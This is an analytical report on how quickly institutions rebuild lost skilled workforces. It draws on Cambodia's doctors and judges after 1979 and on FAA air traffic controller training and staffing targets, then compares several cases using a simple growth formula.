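According to *Health care clinics in Cambodia* (1995), the country had 700 physicians by 1992, more than before 1975. Their number had recovered within 13 years of 1979, about twice the length of the medical course. The FAA had needed four to five training periods to replace its controllers, but Cambodia had a much lower target, since it had only about one doctor for every 14,000 people before 1975.

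The government also trained large numbers of less qualified staff, including 1,300 physician assistants and 4,000 nurses by 1992. Provincial health departments chose students and sent them back to their home districts after training. A health manager interviewed for *Evolution of policies on human resources for health* recalled the slogan "the one with more knowledge trained the one with no knowledge". The manager thought this had at least put one or two trained people in each local clinic. Standards varied because the courses were outdated and uncoordinated and few trainers were experts. The government also attached a traditional healer to each health centre to make up for the lack of modern medical knowledge.

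The health ministry spent years sorting out the resulting workforce. A 1993 survey described in *A Comprehensive Framework for Human Resources for Health System Development* found 22,000 health workers of varying ability, almost all of them unregistered. They had trained for 59 job categories, which the ministry tried to reduce to 29. In the mid-1990s foreign donors shifted their support from expanding training to improving it, but short courses continued. *Analysis of strategies to attract and retain rural health workers* describes one-year courses for junior nurses and midwives in the 1990s, alongside three-year courses for a higher grade.

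In the mid-1990s, medical students still had to learn from French textbooks and lectures, although few younger Cambodians spoke French. Lim, Cheab and colleagues, most of whom work in Cambodian medical education or health policy, say that rising enrolment has since dealt with the shortage of doctors. They say the main problems now are the quality of training and its relevance to patients' needs.

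*Strengthening Faculty Development through Regional and Global Collaboration* reports a less encouraging figure of 1.1 doctors per 10,000 people, compared with a regional average of 7.7, even though Cambodia's five medical schools produce 600 to 700 graduates a year. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because at that density a population of 17 million would have only about 1,900 doctors, or roughly three years' worth of graduates. The density figure may be old or leave out many private doctors.

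Specialist care took longer to rebuild. *Mental health services in Cambodia* reports that foreign partners, including the University of Oslo, trained 26 psychiatrists between 1994 and 2004. A Cambodian university took over the three-year programme in 2005, and the country later had about 60 psychiatrists, or one for every 260,000 people. Training opportunities shrank when the foreign money ended. By 2012 an estimated 30 per cent of the psychiatrists had left clinical mental health work, as had 90 per cent of the primary care doctors with basic training in it.

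### Replacing the foreign teachers

Other colleges depended on foreign teachers for longer. The Teachers' Training College opened in July 1980 with about 40 Vietnamese professors. It began with students who had started their higher education before 1975. In 1981 it sent 16 graduates to Vietnam for further study, and they joined its staff when they returned in 1983. Cambodians had replaced all the Vietnamese professors by 1987.

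The technical institute, which trained engineers, opened in September 1981 with about 56 Soviet professors. It also sent Cambodians abroad to train, but none had returned to teach by 1989. The agricultural institute, which opened in 1985, was in the same position. It closed briefly in 1990 when the Soviet professors went home. The technical institute might have closed too if the United Nations had not brought back 28 Soviet teachers in 1991.

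The difference probably had several causes. Clayton mentions no returning students at the technical and agricultural institutes, so the institutes may have had to train every future teacher from the beginning. The agricultural institute also had only four years to find replacements, but the technical institute had been open for eight years and still had no Cambodian successors ready.

Foreign help came with political conditions. Vietnamese advisers wrote a policy for the education ministry that ranked political training above technical training. Students had to take five political courses, including Marxist-Leninist theory and the history of revolution. Some of Clayton's interviewees believed what they were taught, while others slept through the classes or repeated the doctrine to pass their exams.

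Cambodian officials had little choice about accepting the political courses, because the United States, its allies and China opposed the Vietnamese occupation and blocked development aid. A former education official told Clayton that he and his colleagues had accepted the courses because nobody else would help them rebuild. The ministry abolished the courses within two years of the Vietnamese leaving in 1989. They had taken up teaching time, but the colleges could drop them without having to replace the technical training.

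### Judges with three months of training

The new government set up courts by decree in May 1980, when almost no lawyers were left. Local party and government committees chose the judges in consultation with the justice minister. In 1982 the government opened a school for judges and prosecutors. Its first course lasted three months, half the length of the first courses for East Germany's "people's judges". The school later extended the course to five months, and then to two years from 1986.

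The teachers had little more training than their students. Some had a first degree in law, but many had only completed the school's own two-year course. Law books were rare, and the school spent part of the teaching time on Marxist-Leninist philosophy.

By the early 1990s Cambodia had 70 to 90 judges, but they heard few cases. The court in Phnom Penh, which served more than 800,000 people, reported only 133 criminal cases between 1981 and 1991, or about 13 a year. One provincial court had held four trials in a decade. Most people took their disputes to village officials or monks instead, as they had often done before the war. The police and army also preferred to deal with suspects themselves.

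The judges had little independence. The justice ministry routinely told them how to handle cases, and in 1989 the Supreme Court told the national assembly that the court was not competent to resolve lawsuits itself. The United Nations supervised a transition to elections in 1992 and 1993 and appointed its own prosecutor for political crimes. He secured four arrests, but in two of the cases the justice minister phoned the judge and told him not to proceed, and the judge obeyed.

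A university law faculty reopened in 1992 with French money. Neilson expected almost 200 students to graduate in 1997, the first new lawyers in 22 years. In the meantime, the United Nations trained 60 lay people for several weeks to defend prisoners.

The judiciary changed much more slowly. Cambodia had 140 judges in 1995, few of whom had studied law at university. The Phnom Penh Post's *The uneven scales of Khmer justice* reported that judges wanted training in matters as basic as how to begin a criminal investigation. In 2004 the World Bank found that only a sixth of the country's 117 judges, or about 20, had law degrees, including just one of the nine on the Supreme Court, according to the Phnom Penh Post's *KRT's 'deficiencies' decried*. This was 25 years after the Khmer Rouge fell and seven years after the new faculty's first class was due to graduate.

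A lack of graduates does not fully explain this. Judges earned $20 a month in the mid-1990s, while a family needed $100 to $200, so the job did not appeal to honest people who could find other work. Forty-two trainees who finished their course in 1995 also could not take up their posts, because the governing parties disagreed about who should sit on the council that appointed judges.

### Lost people, war, poverty and isolation

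Cambodia would have struggled to rebuild even if more of its professionals had survived. Civil war lasted until 1991, and fighting with the Khmer Rouge continued after that. In 1996 the interior and defence ministries still received almost 30 per cent of the budget, compared with 5.6 per cent for education and 4 per cent for health. GDP per head was $237 in 1994. An estimated 90 per cent of school buildings were destroyed during the Khmer Rouge period, along with books and equipment.

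UN emergency agencies worked in Cambodia during the 1980s, but UN development agencies did not start programmes there. CDRI (2025), a Cambodian research institute, describes the effect of this isolation on reconstruction as profoundly debilitating. Clayton's figures cast doubt on a judgement quoted by CDRI that higher education gained little from Soviet-bloc help. Cambodian colleges had produced about 5,700 graduates by 1990, and another 2,650 people had completed degrees abroad, almost all in the Soviet bloc and Vietnam.

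Medicine recovered faster than the courts, although both faced the same war, poverty, isolation and ruined buildings. The number of doctors passed its old level by 1992, while most judges still had no law degree in 2004. The legal profession had lost a larger share of its people, and Neilson mentions no large group of returning law students. The government also wanted doctors more than it wanted strong courts, which could have limited its power.

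Foreign help increased after the aid embargo was lifted, but judges remained poorly trained and dependent on politicians. The number of foreign charities and similar organisations in Cambodia grew from 23 in 1988 to 164 in the mid-1990s, the UN transition cost more than $3 billion, and French, American and UN advisers worked with the ministry and the courts. Neilson therefore doubted the government's claim that war and poverty prevented reform. She mainly blamed the lack of public pressure and the self-interest of powerful people, since a working court could have held officials and soldiers to account.

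The loss of people probably mattered most in the early years, when even a determined government could not have staffed a medical faculty or a court by itself. By the late 1990s, political choices had become a larger obstacle in the courts than the shortage of trained people. But the original loss still affected universities. Times Higher Education's *Cambodia's universities rise from the killing fields* (1999) reports that they were short of qualified lecturers and had no master's courses 20 years after reopening.

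### How far the case applies to a rich country at peace

A rich country that lost its skilled staff in peacetime would recover faster than Cambodia did. Most of its former staff would still be alive, its records and buildings would be intact, and it could pay foreign teachers without accepting their politics.

In other ways, Cambodia's recovery times are too optimistic a guide for other countries. Cambodia regained its old number of doctors quickly because that number was tiny, and a rich country would also want its specialists back. Psychiatry may be a better guide, since Cambodia had trained only 26 psychiatrists by 2004, 25 years after the medical faculty reopened. Cambodia also had a neighbour that could lend it doctors and professors, and hundreds of partly trained students. A country whose training programmes had been closed for decades would not have those students.

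The problem with Cambodia's judges could also arise without a war. A government that fills posts with people who have three months of training gets a service running sooner, but those people may stay for a whole career and train their successors. Replacing them later means dismissing experienced staff, and retraining them takes them away from their work.

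## How long skilled public jobs take to learn today

The jobs in the table below take about 18 months to 15 years to learn, whereas Cambodia's new judges started work after three months of training. Most of the controller figures come from the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), a study that Congress requested. The technician figure comes from the FAA's 2026 plan for that workforce. Some of the other figures are decades old, so the last column gives their dates.

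| Job | Time to hire | Time to proficiency | Training yield | What marks proficiency | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller at a regional centre | 6–10 months for most | 4.3 years | 46% | Certification on every position in an area | Hired in 2019; hiring time from 2024 |
| Controller at a less complex airport facility | 6–10 months for most | About 2 years | 55% (all airport facilities) | Same | Same |
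| Experienced recruit at a busy airport facility | | About 2.5 years | About 80% | Same | 2010–2024 |
| Certified controller moving to a new facility | | About 1.5 years | | Same, at the new facility | 2010–2024 |
| Air traffic technician | | 2 years or more | | Certified professional technician grade | 2026 |
| Revenue agent | | A little over 2 years | At most 77% | End of the training course | 2023; yield from 1989 |
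| Graduate recruit at the nuclear regulator | 53 days | More than 18 months | | Qualification for the particular work | 2026 |
| Nuclear weapons designer | | About 10 years | | | Late 1980s |
| Lead designer of a nuclear submarine | | 10–15 years | | Able to lead a whole design | 2005 |

The last two rows are experts' estimates of when someone can do the hardest work, so they are not directly comparable with the time it takes to earn a certificate.

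The FAA's official estimate of how long its technicians take to train is ambiguous. These technicians maintain about 74,000 pieces of equipment, including radars and runway lights. In most of its plan, the FAA says that recruits take two years on average to become certified professional technicians, but in one passage it says that they need about two years to learn at least one system, and longer to become certified on several. The longer estimate is more plausible because, according to the plan, recruits need practical experience as well as formal courses. The FAA cannot staff every shift at 67 facilities, and expects to reach its target of 5,300 certified technicians in fiscal 2029.

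### Why estimates for controllers range from two years to six

New air traffic controllers take two to three years to certify, according to the FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025) gives two to six years, but it counts from the application instead of the start of training, so both can be right. The time also varies greatly by facility.

A recruit bound for a small airport tower might wait six months to enter the academy and certify two years later, taking two and a half years in all. A recruit bound for a regional centre might wait ten months and then take the average 4.3 years to certify, or just over five years in all. If the second recruit also needed a further psychological evaluation, which has taken more than two years on average, the total would exceed six years.

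Ordinary applicants have also faced long waits. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in 2025 that getting a place at the academy could take more than a year, according to WBHM's *Inside a school that’s working to fix the U.S. shortage*. The FAA now processes applications continuously instead of in large batches, and says this has cut the wait by more than four months in some cases.

The FAA's figure of two to three years is closer to its three-year goal for regional centres than to actual training times there. The National Academies found that average training time at the centres rose from 3.1 years for people hired in fiscal 2010 to 4.3 years for those hired in fiscal 2019. The pandemic probably caused part of the increase, since many facilities stopped or slowed live training while the 2019 recruits were learning. Later recruits may therefore qualify faster, but many were still in training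 when the study appeared.

The FAA calls training capacity the main constraint on growth. The National Academies put the FAA academy's capacity at about 1,800 students a year, fewer than the FAA now hires, although experienced recruits usually skip the academy. Almost all the academy's instructors are retired controllers, and many are reluctant to travel to Oklahoma City for part-time work. Retired controllers can also teach in classrooms and simulators at individual facilities, but they cannot supervise live traffic because they are no longer FAA employees and are out of date with the facility's current practice.

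Live training depends on certified controllers, who are already in short supply. A facility with too few of them may also assign trainees to positions they have already mastered instead of teaching them new ones. This helps the facility handle the day's traffic but delays the trainees' full certification. The National Academies found no general sign of such delays at facilities with many trainees, but thought they could be a problem at some of the largest.

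### Why so few applications produce a controller

GAO followed applications from people without controller experience from fiscal 2017 to 2022. The last stage includes people who were still training at a facility at the end of September 2023 and people who started facility training between then and mid-June 2024.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 106,533 | |
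| Took the aptitude test | 32,615 | 31% |
| Received a provisional offer | 9,107 | 28% |
| Accepted it | 8,442 | 93% |
| Passed medical and security checks | 4,619 | 55% |
| Started at the academy | 3,964 | 86% |
| Finished the academy | 2,610 | 66% |
| Certified or still in training at a facility | 2,258 | 87% |

About 2 per cent of applications reached the last stage. *Why $148,000 pay can't fix the air traffic controller shortage* (John 2026, *Fortune*) describes this as the share of applicants who complete the training. That overstates the completion rate, because some of the 2,258 who reached the last stage had not finished and some will fail.

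The 2 per cent figure is a poor measure of how hard the job is to learn, because more than two-thirds of the applications ended before the aptitude test. The figure was also lowered by a recruitment drive in 2022, which attracted 57,970 applications, over half of the six-year total. Only 1 per cent of the 2022 applications reached the last stage. Without that year, the figure rises to 3.4 per cent.

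The training yield was much higher, with 57 per cent of the people who entered the academy either certified or still in training. For the 2017 applicants, who had had the most time to finish, the figure was 52 per cent, somewhat better than the 41 to 46 per cent of the years after the 1981 strike.

The aptitude test helps predict who will complete training. Of the academy entrants with a perfect score, 64 per cent certified or were still training, compared with 45 per cent of those who scored between 80 and 85. Raising the pass mark would not have prevented most of the FAA's losses, because even the best scorers often dropped out.

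The share of recruits who certify as controllers has fallen as the FAA has hired more people with no background in the work. The National Academies found that 81 per cent of all recruits hired in fiscal 2010 certified, but only 61 per cent of those hired in fiscal 2019. Recruits with earlier controller experience did much better than the rest, and their share of new trainees fell from 37 per cent in fiscal 2019 to 20 per cent in 2023, according to GAO. Australia and Qatar recruit experienced controllers from abroad, but the FAA cannot because its controllers must be US citizens.

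### Record hiring and a lower target

The FAA hired a record 2,235 controller trainees in fiscal 2026, and its academy graduated more than 1,300, according to *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring* (Ryan, 2026). The agency had about 11,000 certified controllers in April 2026.

Many of the new trainees will not become controllers. The FAA expected to lose 951 trainees in fiscal 2026, compared with 215 controllers through retirement. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said in The Spokesman-Review's *FAA cuts target for air traffic control staffing* that 400 to 500 trainees also withdrew during the government shutdown of autumn 2025.

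The FAA's forecast shows how slowly hiring adds certified controllers. The agency plans to hire 6,900 people between fiscal 2026 and 2028 and expects to lose 5,307 from the whole workforce, including trainees. The number of certified controllers would rise by only 618 in those three years, to 11,312. Some of the later recruits would certify after 2028.

In April 2026, Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Hiring 2,300 Air Traffic Controllers in Budget Request* put the shortage of certified controllers at about 3,500. In May, the FAA cut its target for certified controllers from 14,633 to 12,563, which reduced the shortage to about 1,600 without any more controllers having to finish training.

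Most of the cut came from the FAA lowering its assumed "availability factor" from 2.14 to 1.87. The agency multiplies the number of controllers it needs on duty by this factor to allow for leave, training and other duties. If the target is proportional to the factor, the old value would have given about 14,400 controllers, so the change accounts for roughly 1,800 of the 2,070 posts removed. This is an estimate, because the FAA and the controllers' union had developed the old target together using a different model.

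The FAA gives two main reasons for the lower target. It says the new factor measures controllers' availability more accurately, and credits a review by the Transportation Research Board, the part of the National Academies that carried out the staffing study. It also says better scheduling will let it manage with fewer people. The agency plans to use automated scheduling tools to reduce overtime (Cooper, 2026, *FAA slashes hiring target, saying it can keep the skies safe*).

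Of these reasons, a measurement error would justify a lower target immediately, but better scheduling would justify one only after the new tools worked. Local managers still draw up schedules by hand, and the FAA never managed to deploy a scheduling package it bought in 2012.

The FAA wants controllers to spend more than five hours of each eight-hour shift directing traffic, up from about four, and calculates that this would provide enough extra capacity to meet the new target. But the average has not reached five hours in any year since at least 2008, when it was 4.7. Overtime rose from 1.7 per cent in 2013 to 7.3 per cent in fiscal 2025. Better schedules could reduce overtime, but until they do, it is hard to tell how much spare time controllers have.

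The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, said it had not helped prepare the plan and was reviewing it, according to AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target*. *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA and the union agreed in October on a 2.8 per cent pay rise and new procedures for scheduling, recording time and reassigning controllers. The agreement may help the FAA carry out its plan, but it does not show that the union accepts the lower target.

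Some air traffic controllers distrust both the FAA and their union, NATCA. More than 400 people who identified themselves as FAA controllers warned that the aviation system was at a breaking point, according to *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA* (Giaritelli, 2026).

The choice of whom to count matters as much as the target. The table uses the FAA's staffing figures for September 2025.

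| Who counts | Number | Against the new target of 12,563 | Against the old target of 14,633 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers certified at their current facility | 10,693 | 1,870 short | 3,940 short |
| Those, plus certified controllers retraining after a move | 11,694 | 869 short | 2,939 short |
| Everyone at a facility, including new trainees | 14,223 | 1,660 over | 410 short |

When the FAA announced its new, lower target for controllers, it acknowledged that only about 11,000 were certified, which is nearly 1,900 fewer than the target requires. It also said that the plan would "erase the longstanding staffing shortage". By counting trainees towards the new target, the FAA could claim to have more than enough controllers, though it has not done so. It had also lowered its target after the 1981 strike.

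The FAA also plans to adopt a measure that counts trainees as fractions of a certified controller. This is a sensible way to estimate how much traffic a facility can handle today, since partly trained controllers do some of the work alone. It is less useful for judging whether the agency has rebuilt its skilled workforce, because many trainees will fail and the rest still take up instructors' time.

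A lower target could be right. The FAA says traffic is 16 per cent below its peak in fiscal 2000, while the number of controllers is only 3 per cent lower. GAO's comparison starts in 2015 and shows flights rising and the workforce shrinking. Both can be true, so whether the FAA looks overstaffed or understaffed depends largely on the starting year. A better test would be whether facilities that reach the new target can handle their traffic without regular overtime or staffing delays.

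### What certification leaves out

An air traffic controller's certificate applies to one facility, so a controller who moves to another must certify again. Duffy said in WFTV's *FAA lowers air traffic controller staffing targets* (2026) that this is because every airspace operates differently.

About 700 controllers transfer each year, and those who succeed take about a year and a half to recertify, according to the National Academies. At that rate, roughly 1,000 would be retraining at any time, which matches the FAA's count. They have years of experience, but the FAA does not count them as fully certified until they finish retraining, and some never finish.

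Transfers between facilities also lengthen the route to the busiest airports. The FAA usually starts academy graduates at quieter airport facilities, where fewer of them fail. Those who later move to a busy one take an average of almost five years in total: 1.4 years to reach their first certification, 1.9 years working at the first facility and 1.6 years to certify at the new one.

The New York TRACON, which lost most of its certified controllers in 1981, now depends heavily on trainees. In September 2025 it had 183 controllers and trainees against a target of 160, but only 112 were certified. The FAA had moved responsibility for Newark's traffic to Philadelphia because it could not attract enough controllers to New York. It ordered 17 senior controllers to transfer and offered them $100,000 each.

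Certification can also overstate experience. A newly certified controller has shown that they can handle the facility's normal traffic, but may never have dealt with some of its emergencies. If each controller faced a certain kind of emergency at random, once every five years on average, the chance of having faced it would be 33 per cent after two years on live traffic, 86 per cent after ten years and 98 per cent after 20. Trainees can rehearse emergencies that their instructors know about, but a newcomer and a 20-year veteran still each count as one controller in staffing totals.

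It is harder to show how much those extra years improve performance. Among recruits who had already worked as controllers, 81 per cent certified, compared with 46 to 55 per cent of people who came through the academy in fiscal 2019. Experience probably helped, but many of these recruits had also proved their ability in the armed forces, so the FAA was choosing from a stronger group.

Senior tax auditors likewise find far more unpaid tax per hour than junior ones, partly because they audit larger taxpayers. A fairer test for air traffic controllers would compare error rates among those who certified at the same facility one, five and 20 years ago and handle similar traffic.

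In fiscal 2025 the FAA spent about $12.3 million on bonuses to keep almost 400 controllers and supervisors who were eligible to retire, or roughly $31,000 each. The FAA credits the bonuses with keeping them at work, but only 24 per cent of controllers retire in their first year of eligibility, so some of them would probably have stayed without the bonuses.

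## What makes a workforce slow or quick to rebuild

The time one recruit takes to train does not determine how long an institution takes to recover. The table compares the seven cases, with separate rows for cases that cover several groups. M marks a figure based on counts or dates in the records, and J marks a judgement, which may be an expert's estimate or an inference from incomplete figures.

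| Case | Share lost | Who remained | Recovery time, by measure | Former staff who returned | Who taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air traffic controllers, 1981 | About two-thirds of all controllers (M) | 3,400 to 5,000 fully certified controllers, and supervisors (M) | Service: 2.3 years (M). Headcount: 9 years, though the totals count different groups (M). Proficient staff: 12–15 years (J). Hardest work: New York centre had replaced 23% of its losses after 4 years (M) | About 500 of 10,400 (M) | Remaining controllers |
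| US tax auditors, 2010s and 2025 | 40% in 2011–20, 33% in 2025 (M) | About 7,800 revenue agents (J) | Headcount: not recovered since 2010 (M) | 39% of dismissed probationers, in all jobs (M) | Experienced agents |
| US nuclear weapons staff | Almost everyone who could make Fogbank (J); no count for designers | Working laboratories and a pilot plant | Fogbank: 2.5 years from the plant's opening, 8 from the start of the programme (M). New designs: no full test since 1992 (M) | Unknown | Designers with test experience taught new designers |
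| British submarine builders, 1990s | Over three-quarters of the yard's workforce (M) | About 3,000 employees (M) | Hardest work: 13 years from contract to first boat in service (J). Old pace of building: not recovered by 2026 (M) | Unknown | Colleagues and about 100 Americans |
| Builders of nuclear power stations | No count for France; US bachelor's degrees fell 86% (M) | Operating reactors and some university departments | Flamanville 3: 17 years from first concrete to the grid (M). US degrees: three-quarters of their peak after 12 years, then a fall (M) | Unknown | Surviving departments; a French welding school from 2022 |
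| Purge: German courts, 1945 | About 60% of staff in the American zone, partly because of the war (M) | The remaining 40%, including elderly judges and refugees | Proficient staff: about 5 years (J) | Most (J) | Most were already trained |
| Purge: Turkish courts, 2016 | About a quarter of judges and prosecutors (M) | About 11,000 (J) | Headcount: within 4 years (M). Experience: not recovered by 2020 (J) | Very few (M) | Unknown |
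| Purge: Iraqi ministries, 2003 | Up to about 100,000 people (J) | Deputies and junior staff | No reliable figure | Some | Unknown |
| Cambodian doctors, 1979 | About 90% (J) | 45 to 57 doctors and 728 students | Headcount: within 13 years (M) | Few | Surviving doctors and Vietnamese doctors |
| Cambodian judges, 1979 | 97–99% of legal professionals (J) | 6 to 12 legal professionals (J) | Proficient staff: not recovered after 25 years (J) | Almost none | People with short training themselves |

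Only three rows allow a fair comparison between recovery time and the time needed to train one recruit. The FAA took between four and five training periods to regain its certified controllers, Cambodia took about two to regain its doctors, and West Germany's courts took less than one. The American tax auditors and the Cambodian judges have taken much longer to recover, but political choices explain a large part of both delays. The FAA is therefore the only clear example of an institution that took several times longer to recover than a recruit took to train.

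### A formula for growth

Certified workers have to teach the trainees, so the number an institution can train grows with its certified workforce. Over one training period of T years, the certified workforce multiplies by:

g = (1 − a)^T + k·y

Here a is the share of certified workers who leave each year, k is the number of trainees per certified worker, and y is the training yield. The first term is the share of existing workers who stay for the whole period, and the second is the number of new certified workers for each existing one. In the imaginary dam inspectorate, nobody left, each inspector had one trainee on average, and half of the trainees qualified, so the workforce multiplied by 1.5 every three years.

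For the controllers, T was about three years. If 5 per cent left each year, 86 per cent would remain after three years. If each certified controller also produced one more in that time (k·y = 1), g would be 1.86. At that rate, the 3,400 certified controllers whom McLure counted after the strike would grow to 8,300 in about 4.3 years. The FAA had 8,300 at the end of September 1985, 4.2 years after the strike.

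Setting k·y to 1 calibrates the formula to produce this match, so the match is not evidence that the formula is right.

The value is at least plausible. According to Broach's volume, 5,136 trainees entered the system in 1982 and 1983, or 1.5 for each certified controller McLure counted. About 71 per cent of academy graduates from the 1981–85 courses certified at their first facility, so k·y is about 1.1. But many who entered in 1983 were probably still training in September 1985. Some of the growth must have come from reinstated controllers and from trainees who had stayed at work during the strike.

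The starting number is also uncertain. McLure, testifying for GAO, said 3,400 certified controllers remained, but GAO reported 5,000 in 1991. If 5,000 remained, k·y would have to be about 0.58 for the number to reach 8,300 by September 1985.

If k·y stays at 1, the formula predicts too many controllers for later years. It gives about 15,400 certified controllers in September 1988, but the FAA had 9,858 then and 10,824 two years later. To match this slower growth, k·y would have to fall to about 0.3. The FAA had lowered its target and reduced its intake, so it was no longer trying to grow as fast as its instructors allowed.

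If the early pace had continued, the FAA would have regained its 13,200 certified controllers in about 6.6 years, or eight years using GAO's higher starting number. It actually took 12 to 15 years, which suggests that slower growth after 1985 accounted for roughly a third to a half of the recovery time.

The next table starts with 3,400 certified controllers and changes one condition at a time.

| Condition | Years to reach 8,300 | Years to reach 13,200 |
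|---|---|---|
| Calibrated values | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Training takes 1.5 years instead of 3 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Training yield rises by half, for example from 41% to 61% | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| 2,000 former controllers requalify after six months | 2.6 | 4.8 |

Halving the training time has the largest effect because each new controller can start teaching sooner. The last row assumes that instructors train no new recruits for the first six months, but getting back 2,000 people still helps almost as much as raising the yield by half. The FAA would have needed to take back about 2,270 people, or 22 per cent of those it fired, to end up with 2,000 at the 88 per cent success rate of the reinstated controllers.

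A crowded intake may raise k but lower y. A centre that trains 125 people with a yield of 65 per cent gains 81 controllers, the same number as a centre that trains 100 with a yield of 81 per cent. These yields are close to the FAA's results for the early 1980s and around 1990, although crowding may explain only part of the difference.

Slow hiring matters less in the formula because an agency can process its next recruits while the current ones train, but good applicants may take other jobs while they wait. GAO's *Recruitment, Hiring, and Initial Training of Safety-Related Personnel* (1988) found that air traffic controller candidates waited an average of 11.5 months to enter the academy, and that the FAA had lost more than 2,500 top candidates to other employers.

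### The factors in order of importance

The seven cases differ too much for a statistical ranking of what sped up or slowed recovery, so the order below is a judgement about how much each factor changed recovery times.

The first factor is whether there is a reserve of former staff to draw on. The German courts are the clearest example, because they filled most of their posts with people who already knew the law. GAO's *The Air Traffic Control Work Force Opposes Rehiring Fired Controllers* (1986) found that 38 per cent of serving controllers favoured taking some of the fired controllers back, and over 90 per cent of those gave faster recertification as a reason. However, most of the probationers dismissed by the IRS did not return, even though they had been away for only a few months.

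A government can keep experienced workers in reserve before it needs them. The Mitchell Institute's *Want Combat Airpower* (2025), a think-tank study of the US Air Force, recommends preserving and expanding National Guard and reserve units to keep experienced pilots available after they leave active duty.

The next factor is the number of surviving instructors, and the FAA is the best example. The US Air Force has a similar problem today. RAND's *Hurry Up and Wait* (2024) reports that fighter squadrons have too few experienced pilots and instructors to train their growing number of new pilots on time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Many Aircrew?* reported in 2014 that squadrons had to keep a mix of 45 per cent new and 55 per cent experienced aviators, which limits k to about 0.8. An earlier study, RAND's *The Air Force Pilot Shortage*, warned that inexperience "feeds on itself" in fighter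 units.

The New York radar room is a partial exception, because it lost a larger share of its certified controllers than the New York centre but replaced them faster.

The third factor is steady demand, and the gap in orders at the Barrow submarine yard shows why it matters. RAND criticised the Ministry of Defence for failing to foresee the gap's effects and to include the cost and time of rebuilding in its plans, though it did not argue that the ministry should necessarily have avoided the gap. Steady demand does not guarantee a quick recovery, however. The FAA's recovery was slow even though it had plenty of traffic throughout.

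Having live work to practise on is a closely related factor, but an institution can have one without the other. French engineers had reactors to maintain but none to build, and judges in Phnom Penh had posts but few cases. *Fixes to Pilot ‘Crisis’ Tied to Fleet Size, Flying Hours, Reserves*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force also has too few aircraft for its combat pilots to train on. Too much work can also hinder training. At the New York centre, traffic grew while certified controllers were scarce, which left them less time to teach.

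Having schools that still train people for the profession ranks fifth. Cambodia's returning medical students made up for much of the shortage of doctors because they had already completed part of their course. Turkey had enough law graduates to replace the judges it dismissed, but the graduates lacked the judges' experience. The FAA tried to develop a supply of college-trained recruits as it rebuilt its workforce. Three colleges were taking part by January 1991, and GAO expected the programme to provide about 230 candidates a year when fully running, but the FAA needed 1,500 a year.

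Outside teachers made a clear difference at Barrow, but Cambodia's technical institute had Soviet professors for eight years without producing Cambodian successors. Outside teachers rank sixth because most of the institutions still had some instructors of their own. They would rank first for an institution with no instructors of its own, because the formula gives no growth when the starting number is zero.

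Pay matters most when it is too low to live on, as it was for Cambodian judges. Above that level, higher pay may mainly move staff from one workplace to another. In 1989, an FAA project offered up to 20 per cent extra pay at nine facilities. GAO found that 45 per cent of the staff these facilities added were new hires, although the FAA had wanted experienced controllers. Only two of the radar approach facilities gained any experienced controllers, and together they gained 17. Of the 14 experienced controllers who transferred to the New York radar room, eight came from the nearby Kennedy and La Guardia towers, which did not offer the bonus.

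The last factor is record-keeping. Keeping too few records caused problems in the Fogbank case, but Livermore's early tests failed even with access to the documents at Los Alamos. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (2012) argues that submarine programmes should document their lessons and reinforce them from time to time, because skills fade between projects. It adds that readers need to understand the circumstances of the earlier programme, since not every lesson will apply to the next one.

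### Selection bias and quick recoveries

The seven cases probably make rebuilding look slower than it usually is, because they attracted historians and auditors by being difficult recoveries. An office that loses a tenth of its staff and replaces them within two years is unlikely to attract the same attention.

Rebuilding takes longer after a larger loss. With the calibrated values for the controllers, an institution could replace up to 46 per cent of its certified workers within one training period if it filled every training place at once. After losing three-quarters, it would need more than two training periods. Most of the institutions in the table lost well over half of their skilled staff.

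Turkey's schools and the IRS division for large businesses replaced staff quickly. Both could hire people who had learned much of the job elsewhere.

Outside training capacity can help a workforce rebuild. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States entered the Second World War with a small and not especially skilled pilot corps, then paid the civil aviation industry to train pilots while it increased aircraft production. In the formula, civilian instructors raised k before the armed forces had enough instructors of their own, and the new aircraft provided live practice.

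Germany and Japan did much worse. By the end of the war, Germany was building fighters faster than it had before the war, but it lacked the pilots to use them effectively. Japan had also lost much of its combat pilot corps and turned to suicide attacks by inexperienced pilots.

The American example is only partly comparable with the seven cases, because the United States was expanding its pilot corps, not replacing one it had lost. It also had a civilian industry whose workers had a similar skill. A tax agency might likewise hire from accounting firms, but no civilian industry designs nuclear warheads. Even without such an industry, a country can create a new workforce quickly if it gives the work very high priority and can draw on excellent scientists, as the wartime bomb project showed.

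### Whether the old headcount is the right standard

Another objection is that some of the lost posts were unnecessary, so an institution could recover fully without refilling them. Later traffic figures give some support to the FAA's view that it had too many controllers before the strike. Airline take-offs and landings at airports with FAA towers rose from about 10 million in 1981 to almost 13 million in 1990, while the number of certified controllers fell by 18 per cent.

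Automation was not the main reason, at least in the early years. In 1986 McLure said that the first major labour-saving features of the FAA's planned computer system would not be available until at least the early 1990s. The agency relied heavily on overtime, and may also have accepted a lower margin of safety. GAO's *Problems Facing the Air Traffic Control Work Force* reports that the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body, compared the 1985 system with its 1981 evaluation and concluded that the system was not unsafe but was less safe than before the strike.

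The measured recovery time for proficient staff is shorter when the standard is lower. The FAA's 1985 goals implied about 9,400 certified controllers nationally. The agency had passed that number by September 1988, and probably did so about six years after the strike. Congress set a higher goal of 10,450 for the end of fiscal 1988, which the agency reached only in the year to September 1990. Even by the lower standard, recovery probably took about two training periods.

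The old headcount can also be too low a standard, as it was for Cambodia, which had very few doctors even before 1975.

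## Whether simulators and AI tutors can shorten the training

In the growth formula, halving the training time sped up recovery more than any other change. Simulators and AI tutors could shorten formal instruction, practice on rare events, feedback and the wait for a free instructor. They can do much less to shorten the rest. Vetting depends on doctors and security investigators. Trainees still have to handle real traffic or real tax returns under supervision and learn the conditions at their own workplace. The government sets the legal minimum periods, and it waived them for controllers after 1981 without any new technology.

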